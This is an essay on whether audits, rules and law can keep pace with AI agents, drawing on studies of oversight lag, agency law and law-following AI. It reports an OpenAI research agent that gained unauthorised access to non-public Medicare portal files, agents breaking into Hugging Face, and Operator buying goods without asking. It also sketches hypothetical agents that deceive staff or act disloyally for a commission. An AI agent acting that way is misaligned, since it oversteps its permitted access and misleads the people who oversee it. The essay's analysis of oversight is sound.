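The faster an agent works, the more errors it can make before an audit finds them. With yearly audits, an error that begins at a random time continues for six months on average before the next audit. In that time, about 125 working days, an agent that proposes 2,000 payments a day and gets 1 per cent of them wrong produces 2,500 bad proposals. A clerk who handles 80 payments a day with the same error rate produces 100.

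Periodic audit also relies on different workers making different mistakes. Suppose ten clerks each have an independent 5 per cent chance of misreading a new discount rule. There is about a 91 per cent chance that at most one of them gets it wrong, and a lone clerk's mistake tends to come to light because colleagues treat the same kind of invoice differently. If ten copies of one model replace the clerks and all read the rule alike, there is a 95 per cent chance that none gets it wrong and a 5 per cent chance that all do. The average number of misreadings is the same, but when the copies are wrong, they all treat that kind of invoice the same way, so the mistake looks like company policy.

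Shared errors are in one respect easier to find and fix. If every discounted invoice is wrong, an auditor needs to look at only one to find the error, and a single correction then reaches every copy. But if discounted invoices make up 0.5 per cent of payments, a random sample of 60 payments will contain none about 74 per cent of the time. The auditor would do better to sample some payments from each kind of invoice and each model version.

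Monitoring an agent while it works can cut the delay in detecting errors from months to hours. In the bracket case, a simple program could have raised an alarm when the order numbers on the three documents differed. But a monitor mainly catches problems its designers thought of, and somebody has to respond to the alarms. Auditors therefore still need to check, among other things, which alarms staff ignored and who last changed the thresholds. A cheaper option, between yearly audits and constant monitoring, is to test the agent on a fixed set of past invoices whenever its model, instructions or tools change. In their guidance on model risk, bank supervisors have long expected banks to do something similar when they change their models.

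### Oversight in six German agencies

Testing after every change works only if the people responsible for oversight hear about the change and have time to respond. Schmitz and colleagues examined whether public bodies are equipped for this. They reviewed the literature on public administration and on agents, and hypothesized that existing structures would only partly suit agents. They then interviewed six German officials, each from a different agency (three federal, two state and one municipal). Each interview was planned to last about half an hour.

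These agencies reviewed compliance in response to particular events, such as a new project, a new kind of data, an added feature, or a move from a trial to an internal prototype. A vendor's model update might not prompt a review, especially if the vendor doesn't announce it. Oversight was generally well established only where the law required it, as with data protection. Only one interviewee could name a body with formal authority over AI specifically.

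Relations between compliance units and project officials were often adversarial. Compliance units sit apart from the projects they review and can veto them, and approval frequently took several rounds of redefining the project. Some officials reported censoring themselves or shrinking a project before showing it to the compliance unit. People who expect conflict have a reason to disclose less, which leaves an auditor with an incomplete record from the start.

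Schmitz and colleagues propose oversight that is centrally coordinated but distributed. The departments that use agents would monitor them day to day, and specialist units could test them before deployment and audit them occasionally. Some central oversight would remain because staff who work with an agent all day may come to assess cases as it does. The interviews provide some support for the proposal, since officials who had worked in mixed steering teams or informal networks of AI specialists reported more successful projects. The obvious obstacle is workload. Interviewees said staff outside the digital units were already very busy, had few digital skills, and tended to regard overseeing imperfect tools as another burden.

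The paper claims "strong evidence" for its hypothesis, but six interviews are too few to support that claim. The interviewer coordinated the course the officials came from, and he told them his assumptions and reasons beforehand. Most people on the course did not volunteer, often because of security or privacy concerns, so the sample may leave out the most guarded agencies. All six officials worked under German administrative law and custom. The interview script began by explaining what an agent is, and only two of its ten questions were specifically about agents. The interviews are therefore useful testimony about how six agencies oversee software. The conclusion that agents will make the problems worse is the researchers' own inference, though a plausible one, since agents produce more events and cross more departmental boundaries.

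### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows how long an agent's actions can go unnoticed even when they are recorded. On 18 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally to research public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

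Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The access took place early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, 54 days later. On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay between access and notice at 84 days rather than 83 because it counts from the American date.

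For the first 54 days, OpenAI could have discovered the access from records it had. It began to review its agents' earlier activity only after some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Information Age reports that the review covered "billions" of runs. Another incident prompted this review, much as a new project prompts one in the German agencies.

OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Better logs might have sped up that work, but only a duty to report by a deadline would have obliged the company to give an early warning. In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report such incidents quickly, according to Information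 Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review behind the plans asks officials only to consider reporting deadlines and creates no duty yet.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Services Australia did not detect the access either, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would ask why. Conventional audits had already found the agency slow and underprepared. In IDM's *ANAO Report finds Cybersecurity shortcomings*, the Australian National Audit Office rates the design of the agency's procedures for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective". IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* covers a separate audit, which found that the agency had processed just 27 per cent of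 confirmed data breaches within the required time between July 2019 and June 2025. Neither finding explains why the agency missed this access, but both concern problems unrelated to agents. Periodic audits could diagnose those problems but could not make the agency fix them.

OpenAI's description of what its agent did also changed. In the email of 10 September quoted by Information Age, the company said it had found no evidence of access to credentials. The later statement reported by IT-Online lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Further investigation may explain the discrepancy, but the discrepancy is a good reason for an auditor to ask for the logs instead of a developer's summary.

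The case is limited as evidence about audits because the agent came from outside Services Australia, which had never approved it and had no record of its instructions. An organisation that runs its own agents starts with much more information.

### Whether better logs and identities are enough

A defender of adaptation can reply that existing audits would be enough for these cases if the records were better. The identity scheme proposed by Hadfield and colleagues gives this reply some support. An agent would register with a third party, which would link it to a responsible legal person and issue an identifier that works like a licence plate. Anyone dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for more information. Hadfield and colleagues argue that the scheme could start without new legislation or a new government body because existing and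 proposed technical standards already support its main parts.

For the disputed payment, the reply is largely right. Once the agent has its own identity and a secure log, an ordinary auditor using ordinary methods can find the error and the person who delegated the authority. Giving a new worker its own login is a very clear case of adaptation. IDM's *Enterprise Cyber Incident Costs Surge 219% in 2025 says ACSC* reports that Australia's cyber security agency includes event logging in its four priorities for organisations and warns that attackers benefit where it is missing.

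The reply is harder to apply to the Medicare case. Services Australia could have used an identifier to find out whom to call, but only if the agent had presented it and somebody had noticed the visit. Hadfield and colleagues do not claim that identities are enough, and they also want AI companies to publish regular reports, perhaps quarterly, on how their models behave in use, including attempts to escape control and signs of collusion between agents.

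Better records also don't slow the pace at which an agent changes or make its copies' errors independent. Without altering its audit, a company can address both problems by having the vendor freeze the model version between audits, checking the agent's work with a different model, and leaving a share of the invoices to human clerks for comparison. These measures make the agent more like the workforce that the yearly audit was designed for. However, a frozen model goes without improvements and security fixes, and different models may still share some errors.

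A company that wants to use each update as soon as it is released needs to test its agent after every change and monitor it between tests. That means restructuring its control system, even if no job title or law changes. The accounts-payable company could probably freeze its agent for three months at a time. OpenAI could not have frozen a model it was still training, so in the Medicare case only closer monitoring could have shortened the 54 days.

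## Whether oversight changes too slowly

A company that decides to monitor its agents more closely has to design the new controls, pay for them and train people to use them, and its vendor may release several new models before it has finished. Legislatures and regulators usually take longer still. Oversight lag is the delay between a change in technology and the matching change in the rules and procedures that govern it. Advocates of restructuring can turn it into an argument:

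1. Agents change substantially within months.
2. Laws and organisational procedures change over years.
3. The mismatch causes harm, or keeps people from benefits they could have had.
4. Therefore, institutions must change now.

### Collingridge's dilemma and the pacing problem

David Collingridge published an early version of this argument in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). As Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Collingridge set two conditions for avoiding a technology's bad effects: someone must know that the technology has or will have them, and it must still be possible to change the technology. His "dilemma of control" is that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, when change is easy, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify control. By the time the consequences are apparent,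 "control has become costly and slow".

Collingridge uses the car as an example. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted air pollution from traffic. Today the pollution is obvious, but so much depends on cars that change is difficult. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later law review article, adds that a technology gains supporters with an interest in its survival, and they obstruct efforts to control it.

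This dilemma would arise even if lawmaking were fast. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would still not have known in 1908 which law to pass. Collingridge's argument therefore casts doubt on the conclusion that institutions must change now, because this may be when legislators know least about what agents will do.

The law professor Gary Marchant argues in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) that technology is developing ever faster while legal oversight is, if anything, slowing down because of gridlock in legislatures, heavy procedure in regulatory agencies and delay in the courts. He calls this the "pacing problem" and says it leaves some problems under increasingly obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. The introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a book edited by Marchant, Allenby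 and Herkert (2011), recounts one of his examples of obsolescence. The US Congress tied certain requirements to the ozone standard of the day and made no provision for a new one, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to update the standard periodically.

*Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça, 2026) applies the worry to agents, but its main concern is that agents work too fast for manual checks and periodic reviews. Faster lawmaking would not solve that problem, because it would not give an overloaded reviewer more time. The lag argument is instead about how fast agents improve compared with how fast rules change.

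### How fast agents improve

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its 50 per cent time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimates that this horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, and about every 196 days since 2019. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of cyber tasks that models complete in 80 per cent of attempts.

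If the length of task an agent can do doubles every four months, it will double 12 times in four years, growing by a factor of 2¹², or 4,096. An agent that can do a 16-hour task today could then do one that takes a person 65,536 hours, or more than thirty working years.

The calculation illustrates how much can change while a rule is being prepared, but it would make a poor forecast. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Over four years, task length grows about 175-fold if it doubles every 196 days, and about 87,000-fold if it doubles every 89 days. The trend may also slow down or speed up, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so it could not use them to confirm even the next doubling.

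Longer tasks also do not automatically require new rules. A company that lets its agent draft payments but not release them can keep the same approval rule whether the agent works alone for an hour or a week. The rule fails if, for example, the agent gains access to a new tool or produces more proposals than people can read.

In *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*, an essay on how bureaucracies turn flexible rules into rigid ones, Pahlka (2024) makes the stronger claim that an AI system awaiting public consultation will be outdated after four months, but she cites no measurement. Some uses of AI last much longer, since by her account the US Postal Service has used a form of AI to read handwritten addresses since the 1960s.

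### How long rules take

Pahlka compares those four months with four years, which she cites as GAO's average for notice-and-comment rulemaking. In this process, a US agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and then issues a final version. She expects consultation on the government's own uses of AI to take at least as long.

The original figure is narrower. In a 2009 report, GAO examined 16 rules from four federal bodies and found that they took an average of just over four years from the start of work, as estimated by the agencies, to the final rule. The shortest took eight months and the longest almost fourteen years. Without two very slow rules from the Food and Drug Administration, the average would be about three years. The four years also include the time spent preparing proposals. The stage from proposal to final rule, when the public comments, took about 1.6 years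 on average for the 16 rules. That is a better estimate for the consultation Pahlka has in mind, though still much longer than four months.

Larger samples give shorter times. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* covers 361 rules from 2005 to 2014, each with an economic effect of at least $100 million. The median time from a rule's first listing in the government's public agenda to its final publication was 401 days, and 46 per cent of the rules took less than a year. The institute thinks agencies face too few barriers to regulating, so it has a reason to play down delay. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the advocacy group Public Citizen that also counts from the first listing but finds an average of about 2.5 years for such rules. The difference may be partly because a few very slow rules raise an average more than a median. Neither count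 includes work done before the first listing.

Scholars have argued for decades about whether US rulemaking is "ossified", meaning so burdened with procedure that agencies cannot make the rules they should. Yackee and Yackee (2010), in *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, used data from 1983 to 2006 and concluded that agencies issue many rules and do so relatively quickly. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to a later paper of theirs, objects that agencies rarely meet statutory deadlines. Both findings can be true. A count of finished rules leaves out those that agencies never attempted, and a missed deadline may have been unrealistic.

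Some of the delay is deliberate. *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017), a study of more than 11,000 rules, finds that agencies hurry a rule through when the political climate favours it and otherwise wait for the climate to improve. The Cato Institute makes a similar point with 61 major rules that agencies finished by the end of 2012 under the Dodd-Frank Act on finance and the Affordable Care Act, both of which Congress passed in 2010.

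The European Union's AI Act supports the second premise more strongly. According to Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the original 2021 bill was modeled on product safety law and focused on particular uses of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the bill was still under negotiation, and legislators added requirements for generative AI in the last stages. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that legislators have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is more than six years after the proposal. Here, too, the last part of the delay was a deliberate postponement.

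Guidance can change much faster. Singapore's IMDA revised its framework for agents four months after publishing it, but bank supervisors kept their guidance on model risk for fifteen years before replacing it. A company can change its own approval limits as soon as the responsible managers agree. The table applies the same four-month doubling to several of these processes.

| Process | Time taken | Doublings | Growth in task length |
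|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's revision of its guidance | 4 months | 1 | 2-fold |
| Median major US rule, from the Cato Institute | 13 months | 3.3 | about 10-fold |
| Average major US rule, from Public Citizen | 30 months | 7.5 | about 180-fold |
| Average of 16 US rules, from GAO | 48 months | 12 | about 4,100-fold |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to first high-risk duties | over 72 months | over 18 | over 260,000-fold |

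The last figure is not credible as a prediction, but the table shows that anyone who argues from oversight lag needs to say which rule is too slow. The case for speeding up a statute may not apply to a regulator's guidance or a company's payment manual.

### Whether the delay does harm

A delay in making new rules matters less if older law already covers the case. Negligence law requires reasonable care, so a court can apply it to a company that gave an agent unrestricted access to a bank account, without waiting for a statute on agents. The law that made Air Canada liable for what its customer-service software promised is older than such software, as is the law of agency, which Desai and Riedl use as a specification for AI agents.

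Rules written for one technology can also go out of date sooner than general ones. In the book edited by Marchant and colleagues, Lyria Bennett Moses warns that such rules tend to be based on a temporary state of the technology.

General standards also have weaknesses. Courts mostly apply them after harm has occurred, and until courts have decided some cases, a company has to guess what reasonable care with an agent requires. Artzt and deVadoss's objection that negligence law presupposes a human decision applies here too. Existing law may therefore compensate a supplier whom an agent failed to pay, but give the company little idea beforehand of how much supervision is enough.

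Another objection is that organisations adopt technology slowly, which gives rules time to catch up. Its best-known advocates are the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue for it in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* and the newsletter that continues it. Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, summarises their three stages of technological change. Invention produces a better language model, innovation turns it into a useful product such as a legal research tool, and diffusion brings that product into most law firms. Kapoor and Narayanan count most recent advances in generative AI as invention. In May 2026 they repeated that companies must build products, change their workflows and deal with regulation before a new capability has much economic effect.

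On this view, METR's doubling time greatly overstates how fast an institution has to respond. The software company that He and colleagues studied is a counterexample, since its AI-authored code grew beyond what its human reviewers could handle in little more than a year. But software companies adopt AI unusually quickly, and the German agencies that Schmitz and colleagues studied would probably take much longer to do so.

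New models by themselves are weak evidence about diffusion. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that readers who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood that view. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it. Their newsletter has accepted that agents can now work on some kinds of task for very long periods with little or no human help.

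Critics mostly dispute what Kapoor and Narayanan conclude from AI's slow diffusion. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, grants that adoption is slow in safety-critical fields but argues that Kapoor and Narayanan understate how far AI could transform human life. The journalist Derek Thompson discusses their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he agrees with them about jobs and growth but fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in many fields, in ways its developers cannot foresee. They say he thinks this danger justifies extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release.

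In their answer to Thompson, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can do harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. They propose making society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and schools find and fix weaknesses in their software. They also admit that this requires competent policymaking, and that decades of accumulated procedure have weakened it in the United States. So they accept much of the claim that government is slow, and disagree mainly about the remedy.

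The Medicare incident shows why their concession matters, since Services Australia's slow adoption did not protect it from an outside agent. The absence of a reporting deadline for OpenAI is also an example of what Marchant calls a lack of meaningful oversight. An accounts-payable department is much safer because it decides when to install an agent and what access to give it.

Hadfield rejects the "normal technology" view more directly. She argues that if AI develops as its builders and investors expect, it will disrupt legal systems and regulation itself, so normal legal methods will not be enough. This conclusion depends on a forecast that Kapoor and Narayanan dispute.

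### Opposite conclusions from the same delay

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow for everyone. A finance manager who gets an agent this month cannot wait years for a new statute, so she uses rules that already exist and gives the agent a clerk's limits and a human approver. This is adaptation, and the slower reform is, the stronger her reason for it. A legislator can treat the same delay as a reason to restructure, since every year without reform leaves more agents at work under rules written for people.

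The manager and the legislator can both be right, but the manager's temporary solution may become hard to remove. Once a vendor has built its software around an approval screen and auditors have built their tests around the resulting signatures, either will be expensive for the company to replace. This is Collingridge's problem of late control, applied to a procedure. The legislator runs a similar risk, since people can come to depend on an early statute even if it was based on a wrong guess about agents.

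Organisations can also reduce the lag by adopting the technology more slowly. The accounts-payable company, for example, can postpone a model update until it has tested its controls. The lag argument leaves out this option because it is based on the assumption that institutions can only follow the pace of change.

The manager's solution is good enough only if her approver actually stops bad payments, and the length of the delay in reform doesn't show whether he does. If he does, the company can wait for reform at little risk, but if he doesn't, it needs a different control now, even if the law and the technology don't change.

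### One reform or easier revision

If agents change within months, a single reform soon goes out of date, like the rules it replaced. Suppose a rule suits agents for two years after its evidence is collected. A rule that takes four years to make is then two years out of date on its first day. One that takes 13 months is useful for 11 months, and one that takes four months is useful for 20. The lag argument is therefore a stronger case for making rules easier to revise than for any particular new rule.

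Collingridge, too, recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo its effects, both at little expense. Marchant suggests tools such as compulsory periodic reviews, principles that state an outcome instead of detailed instructions, and sunset clauses, which end a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. The accounts-payable company could similarly put an expiry date on its agent's $15,000 limit, after which the finance manager would have to renew it based on recent payments.

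The tools have known defects. According to the book edited by Marchant and colleagues, legislatures often renew expiring rules without carefully reconsidering them, and principles can become more rigid over time until they work like detailed rules.

Croy objects that keeping a technology easy to correct, as Collingridge advises, means paying for monitoring and for keeping alternatives available, and that nobody can estimate early in the technology's life how much of this is worth buying. He also thinks Collingridge was too pessimistic about prediction, since for most technologies people know something about the effects while there is still time to act. That seems right for payments, where a company already knows about duplicate invoices and altered bank details and can design controls against them before its agent makes a mistake. It has more reason to pay for flexibility where an agent does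 work that no clerk did before.

Slow procedures also have benefits that a faster process might lose. The White House's regulatory review office examined 12 of the rules in GAO's sample, which led to changes in 10 of them, including changes to the regulatory text in five. GAO did not judge whether the changes were improvements. The Cato Institute argues that the analysis behind a rule suffers when agencies hurry. A process that lets officials tighten rules quickly also makes it easy to loosen them, which is a danger if agencies time their decisions to avoid political oversight.

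Hadfield suggests one slow reform that would allow quick revisions afterwards. A law would require developers to register their most advanced models with the government and disclose how they trained and tested them. She expects the threshold for registration to change as models develop. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered, so officials could halt its deployment quickly by suspending the registration. *Radical Optionality* makes a related case for building government capacity while AI's future abilities are still uncertain.

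A legislature would still have to pass such a law at its usual speed, and would then have less say over later changes. Kapoor and Narayanan warn against governing technology by emergency powers and executive orders because normal procedures keep restrictions on liberty under democratic control. An official who suspends a registration under an ordinary statute follows those procedures, but democratic control weakens as the statute leaves more to the official's judgement. Companies face a milder version of this problem. A manager who can change an agent's payment limit in a day needs no faster process, but the company needs a record of who changed the limit and why.

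## The case for fitting agents to existing institutions

Advocates of fitting agents to existing institutions think a finance manager would be right to give a new agent the same limits as a clerk, even if reform were quick. They can argue that existing controls already make someone responsible for the agent's work and reflect lessons from failures she may never have heard of. They can also argue that running agents under familiar rules produces the evidence needed for good reform, whereas rules written today may suit only today's agents.

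### Responsibility without fear of punishment

The argument from responsibility has two premises: existing controls make someone responsible for each action, and they still do when an agent takes the action. If both are true, a company can use an agent without first inventing a way to assign blame.

Financial practitioners often argue that existing controls can be extended to agents. CUInsight's *Welcome the AI agents*, an opinion piece for credit unions, says the structures for governing agents "largely exist" and "simply need to expand". It recommends giving an agent a job description, no more access than the job requires, logging, and separation of duties, as for an employee. A teller cannot approve their own override, so an agent should not be able to either. Khuperkar makes the same argument from the maker-checker rule. He adds that if an agent can only propose actions through a controlled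 layer of software, the bank can pause it at once without retraining anything.

Neither piece reports results from a bank that has tried this, and both go beyond the old controls. The CUInsight piece recommends new AI governance teams and monitoring for drift (gradual change in how an agent performs). Khuperkar expects accountability for AI to become a separate senior function, as risk and compliance did. These are new roles and controls, so "expand" here includes some restructuring.

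The strongest objection is that existing controls work on people partly because people fear the consequences of breaking them. A clerk who pays a friend's false invoice may lose her job or go to prison. Desai and Riedl accept that software has no such awareness of penalties, so the law's usual means of disciplining human agents fail. They reply that technical limits can serve the same purpose as fear, sometimes more reliably. For example, developers can leave software little room to withhold a report that the law requires, while a person can still choose to keep quiet.

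They illustrate this with a historian, Marla, who asks an agent to acquire references to an obscure theory and forgets to set a maximum price. The cheapest copy of one rare book costs $24 million, because two sellers' pricing programs have been reacting to each other. The agent tries to buy it, but the card company declines the purchase because it exceeds Marla's credit limit, which protects her without anyone having to foresee this particular mistake.

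The limit works because an agent usually acts through the interfaces between programs (APIs), where the seller and the bank each decide which requests to accept. Companies, unlike software, respond to penalties, and sellers can refuse to deal with a vendor whose agents cause too many returns and disputed payments. Existing law can back up such a refusal. In March 2026, Desai and Riedl report, a court issued a preliminary injunction against the AI company Perplexity, which had been using its shopping agent on Amazon's site and concealing it. The court acted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is much older than shopping agents.

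Limits of this kind stop only what they measure, so Marla's credit limit would not have stopped her agent from buying a $900 copy that she didn't want. OpenAI's Operator agent was supposed to ask before any significant action but bought a reporter a dozen eggs for $31.43 without asking him. Desai and Riedl suggest that agents explain what they have understood before any hard-to-reverse step, which would give Marla a chance to add a price. They acknowledge that newer agents such as OpenClaw can run any command a person could type, and so get around some barriers. Desai and Riedl rely on logins and identity checks to stop serious misuse, but outside systems do not always keep agents out, as the agent that reached non-public Medicare files shows.

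A spending limit also cannot detect disloyalty. Suppose a user authorises up to $450 for a record player, and the agent pays $350 for a model that another shop sells for $300, because the agent's provider earns a commission on the more expensive sale. The purchase passes every check, although a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train agents to be loyal and to disclose that they are agents, in addition to the industry's usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

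Desai and Riedl oppose legal personhood for agents because it could let companies escape responsibility. In the Air Canada case, the airline suggested that its chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this argument, but Desai and Riedl expect other companies to try it. They compare legal personhood for agents with the history of the corporation, whose limited liability weakened the duties of the people behind it.

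The second premise can still fail where the law makes the holder of a particular job responsible. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) gives the example of an American prison warden who punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note, which leads the pharmacy to withhold his medicine and permanently damages his eyesight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages on her behalf, even though he cannot sue the state itself. If an AI agent ran the prison and forged the same note, he would have nobody to sue for the same injury. The statute applies only to a "person", which excludes the agent. He could not sue the medical staff, because the agent deceived them, and the state would still be immune.

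An advocate of adaptation can answer that the state should not have made an agent the warden. If a human warden must still approve each order, the prisoner has someone to sue. But he must show that she was deliberately indifferent to his medical needs, and she might not have been if the agent had deceived her too. Existing law therefore assigns responsibility only if a person keeps the job and understands what she is approving.

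### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* addresses the problem of punishment differently, by proposing that agents be designed to obey the law even when nobody would catch them breaking it. The article is about future agents that could do anything an expert can do at a computer. Such an agent would be loyal to its principal, the person it acts for, but refuse illegal instructions. O'Keefe and colleagues contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal too much, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

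They do not expect agents to obey every law perfectly. They give priority to constitutional law, the main criminal prohibitions and basic tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence), and would let an agent take some legal risks. They think the case is strongest in government, where they would require anyone deploying an agent to show beforehand that it follows the law.

They find a precedent in company law, which does more than punish violations. American states grant charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve a company that repeatedly breaks the law, and directors must watch for violations by others in the company. But a legislature can only require what engineers can build, and they concede that current training methods often fail to make models obey. Until that changes, even an agent designed to follow the law needs limits enforced by external software. The same weakness affects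 Desai and Riedl's plan to train agents to be loyal.

The proposal also raises a puzzle about what it means for an agent to follow the law. As O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, explains, laws impose duties on persons, and an agent is not a person. Telling it to follow the law is therefore a bit like telling a cow to. He describes two solutions:

- With fictive duties, an agent "breaks the law" if a human who did the same thing would have broken it. The agent has no duty of its own.
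- With actual duties, the law binds the agent itself. The agent becomes a "legal actor", which has duties but need not have any rights.

Fictive duties are easier to introduce because they require no new legal category. They also match how people already speak. For example, people can call a king's act unlawful even if he is immune from prosecution, because they know how a court would judge it if he could be prosecuted.

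O'Keefe nevertheless prefers actual duties, at least in some cases, mainly because an agent's conduct may not be comparable to a human's. Suppose a payments agent tells a supplier that it has sent money when it has not. A court can easily ask whether a clerk who wrote that message would have committed fraud. But suppose 40 copies of the agent each send the supplier one true but incomplete message, and together the messages mislead him. No single clerk could have been in the position of those copies, so the court would have to decide whether to treat them as one actor. O'Keefe adds that a law written only for agents cannot work through fictive duties, since no human could break it. A company also cannot be held liable for its agent's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's, unless the agent had a duty to breach.

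Many offences require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false, and attributing knowledge to software is controversial. *Law-Following AI* suggests several solutions. A court could infer knowledge from the information and instructions the agent received, much as it infers a person's knowledge from the circumstances. Or the law could drop the state-of-mind requirement for agents and forbid them to make any false statement to obtain property.

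Law-following AI is hard to classify because it keeps most of the law's prohibitions but changes whom they bind. A useful test is whether the law has to change. A company can ask its developer for an agent that refuses illegal orders under existing law, and OpenAI's published specification for its models already includes a rule to comply with applicable laws. This adapts the agent to the law, and fictive duties are enough because the developer only needs a standard to build to. A legislature restructures the law so that agents will fit it when it puts duties on agents themselves, or bars public agencies from using an agent until someone has shown that it follows the law. People who agree on every act an agent must refuse can therefore still disagree about whether a statute has to change.

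People who want agents to obey existing law also disagree about the full proposal. O'Keefe considers it an advantage that a legislature that had given agents duties could more easily give them rights later, though it would not have to. Desai and Riedl would probably see this as a danger, because they fear that treating software as an actor leads to personhood and shields companies from liability. The article's answer is that developers and users would keep their own responsibility and gain a duty to ensure that their agents follow the law.

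### Unwritten norms

Even an agent that obeys every statute will face questions that no statute answers. Suppose a supplier whose factory has flooded asks to be paid two weeks early. The contract gives the buyer 30 days to pay, and the payment manual doesn't mention floods. An experienced clerk knows that companies in her trade usually help a long-standing supplier after a disaster, but stop if the supplier reports one every month.

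A proposal related to law-following AI would give agents "normative competence", the ability to infer what a community accepts from what its courts, officials and ordinary members approve and punish. The idea draws on Adam Smith's "impartial spectator", an imagined fair-minded observer whose standards people use to judge their own conduct. Its advocates argue that developers cannot train all of a community's norms into an agent in advance, because norms have gaps and change over time, so the agent has to work them out when it acts.

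They also want agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to buy from a company that ignores court orders. Businesses follow many rules partly because others would otherwise stop dealing with them. If agents replace human buyers and overlook violations, businesses have less reason to comply.

An agent that learns from what people punish can also learn their prejudices, and if thousands of copies shun a supplier over a false rumour, they could ruin it. An agent that avoids only what it expects others to punish would also be close to the henchman that O'Keefe and colleagues warn about. Advocates of normative competence therefore want agents to adhere to a community's rules as well as predict its reactions. They also think agents will need new institutions that can give them authoritative rulings at the speed they work, so their proposal to fit agents to human norms also requires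 some institutional restructuring.

### Lessons from past failures

The argument from experience rests on the premises that organisations often add a control after something has gone wrong, and that people who later redesign the process may not know what went wrong. The idea is often called Chesterton's fence, after the English writer G. K. Chesterton, who advised against removing a fence before finding out why someone had put it up.

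For example, a company may require an employee to phone a supplier before changing the supplier's bank details. This looks like a wasted step to anyone who does not know that fraudsters send emails in suppliers' names with new account numbers. Long-distance trade has many such steps. Desai and Riedl count at least nine in financing an import, from the first contract through several banks and shippers to the final payment, and something can go wrong at each. The practices for handling these risks are so settled that the International Chamber of Commerce has had standard rules for them since 1933.

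Some controls protect people who don't know the controls exist. In 2009 either Desai or Riedl ordered two DVDs from an outside seller on Amazon, and they never arrived. He worried that a dishonest seller had his credit card details, until Amazon told him that it never shares those details with sellers. An engineer who built a shop for agents by copying only what customers can see would leave that protection out.

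One objection is that people can keep following a control after it has stopped working. The maker-checker rule stops a dishonest employee from acting alone. When an agent is the maker, a more likely danger is one mistake repeated across thousands of payments, and an overloaded checker may approve them all. The company is then still following the rule but has lost much of its protection. In this sense, replacing a clerk with an agent is already a redesign, even if the written rules stay the same.

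A defender of adaptation can accept this and still insist on finding out what a control is for before removing it. An institution should also find this out before an agent starts to work under the control, because the control may rely on something only a person does. For instance, a clerk may notice that an email doesn't sound like the supplier it claims to be from, although no procedure tells her to check. The argument from experience therefore puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove a control. It doesn't justify keeping a control when its purpose is known and tests show that it no longer serves that purpose.

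### Evidence for later reform

Adaptation also lets an organisation start now. The premises are that agents will be useful before any reform is ready, and that running them under existing rules produces evidence reformers could not get otherwise. CUInsight describes how a credit union might proceed. Agents would first do internal work, such as summarising new regulations or checking whether loan files are complete, so early mistakes would do little harm. They would then help members apply for loans or dispute transactions, and eventually take limited actions, such as contacting people with overdue payments under an approved policy.

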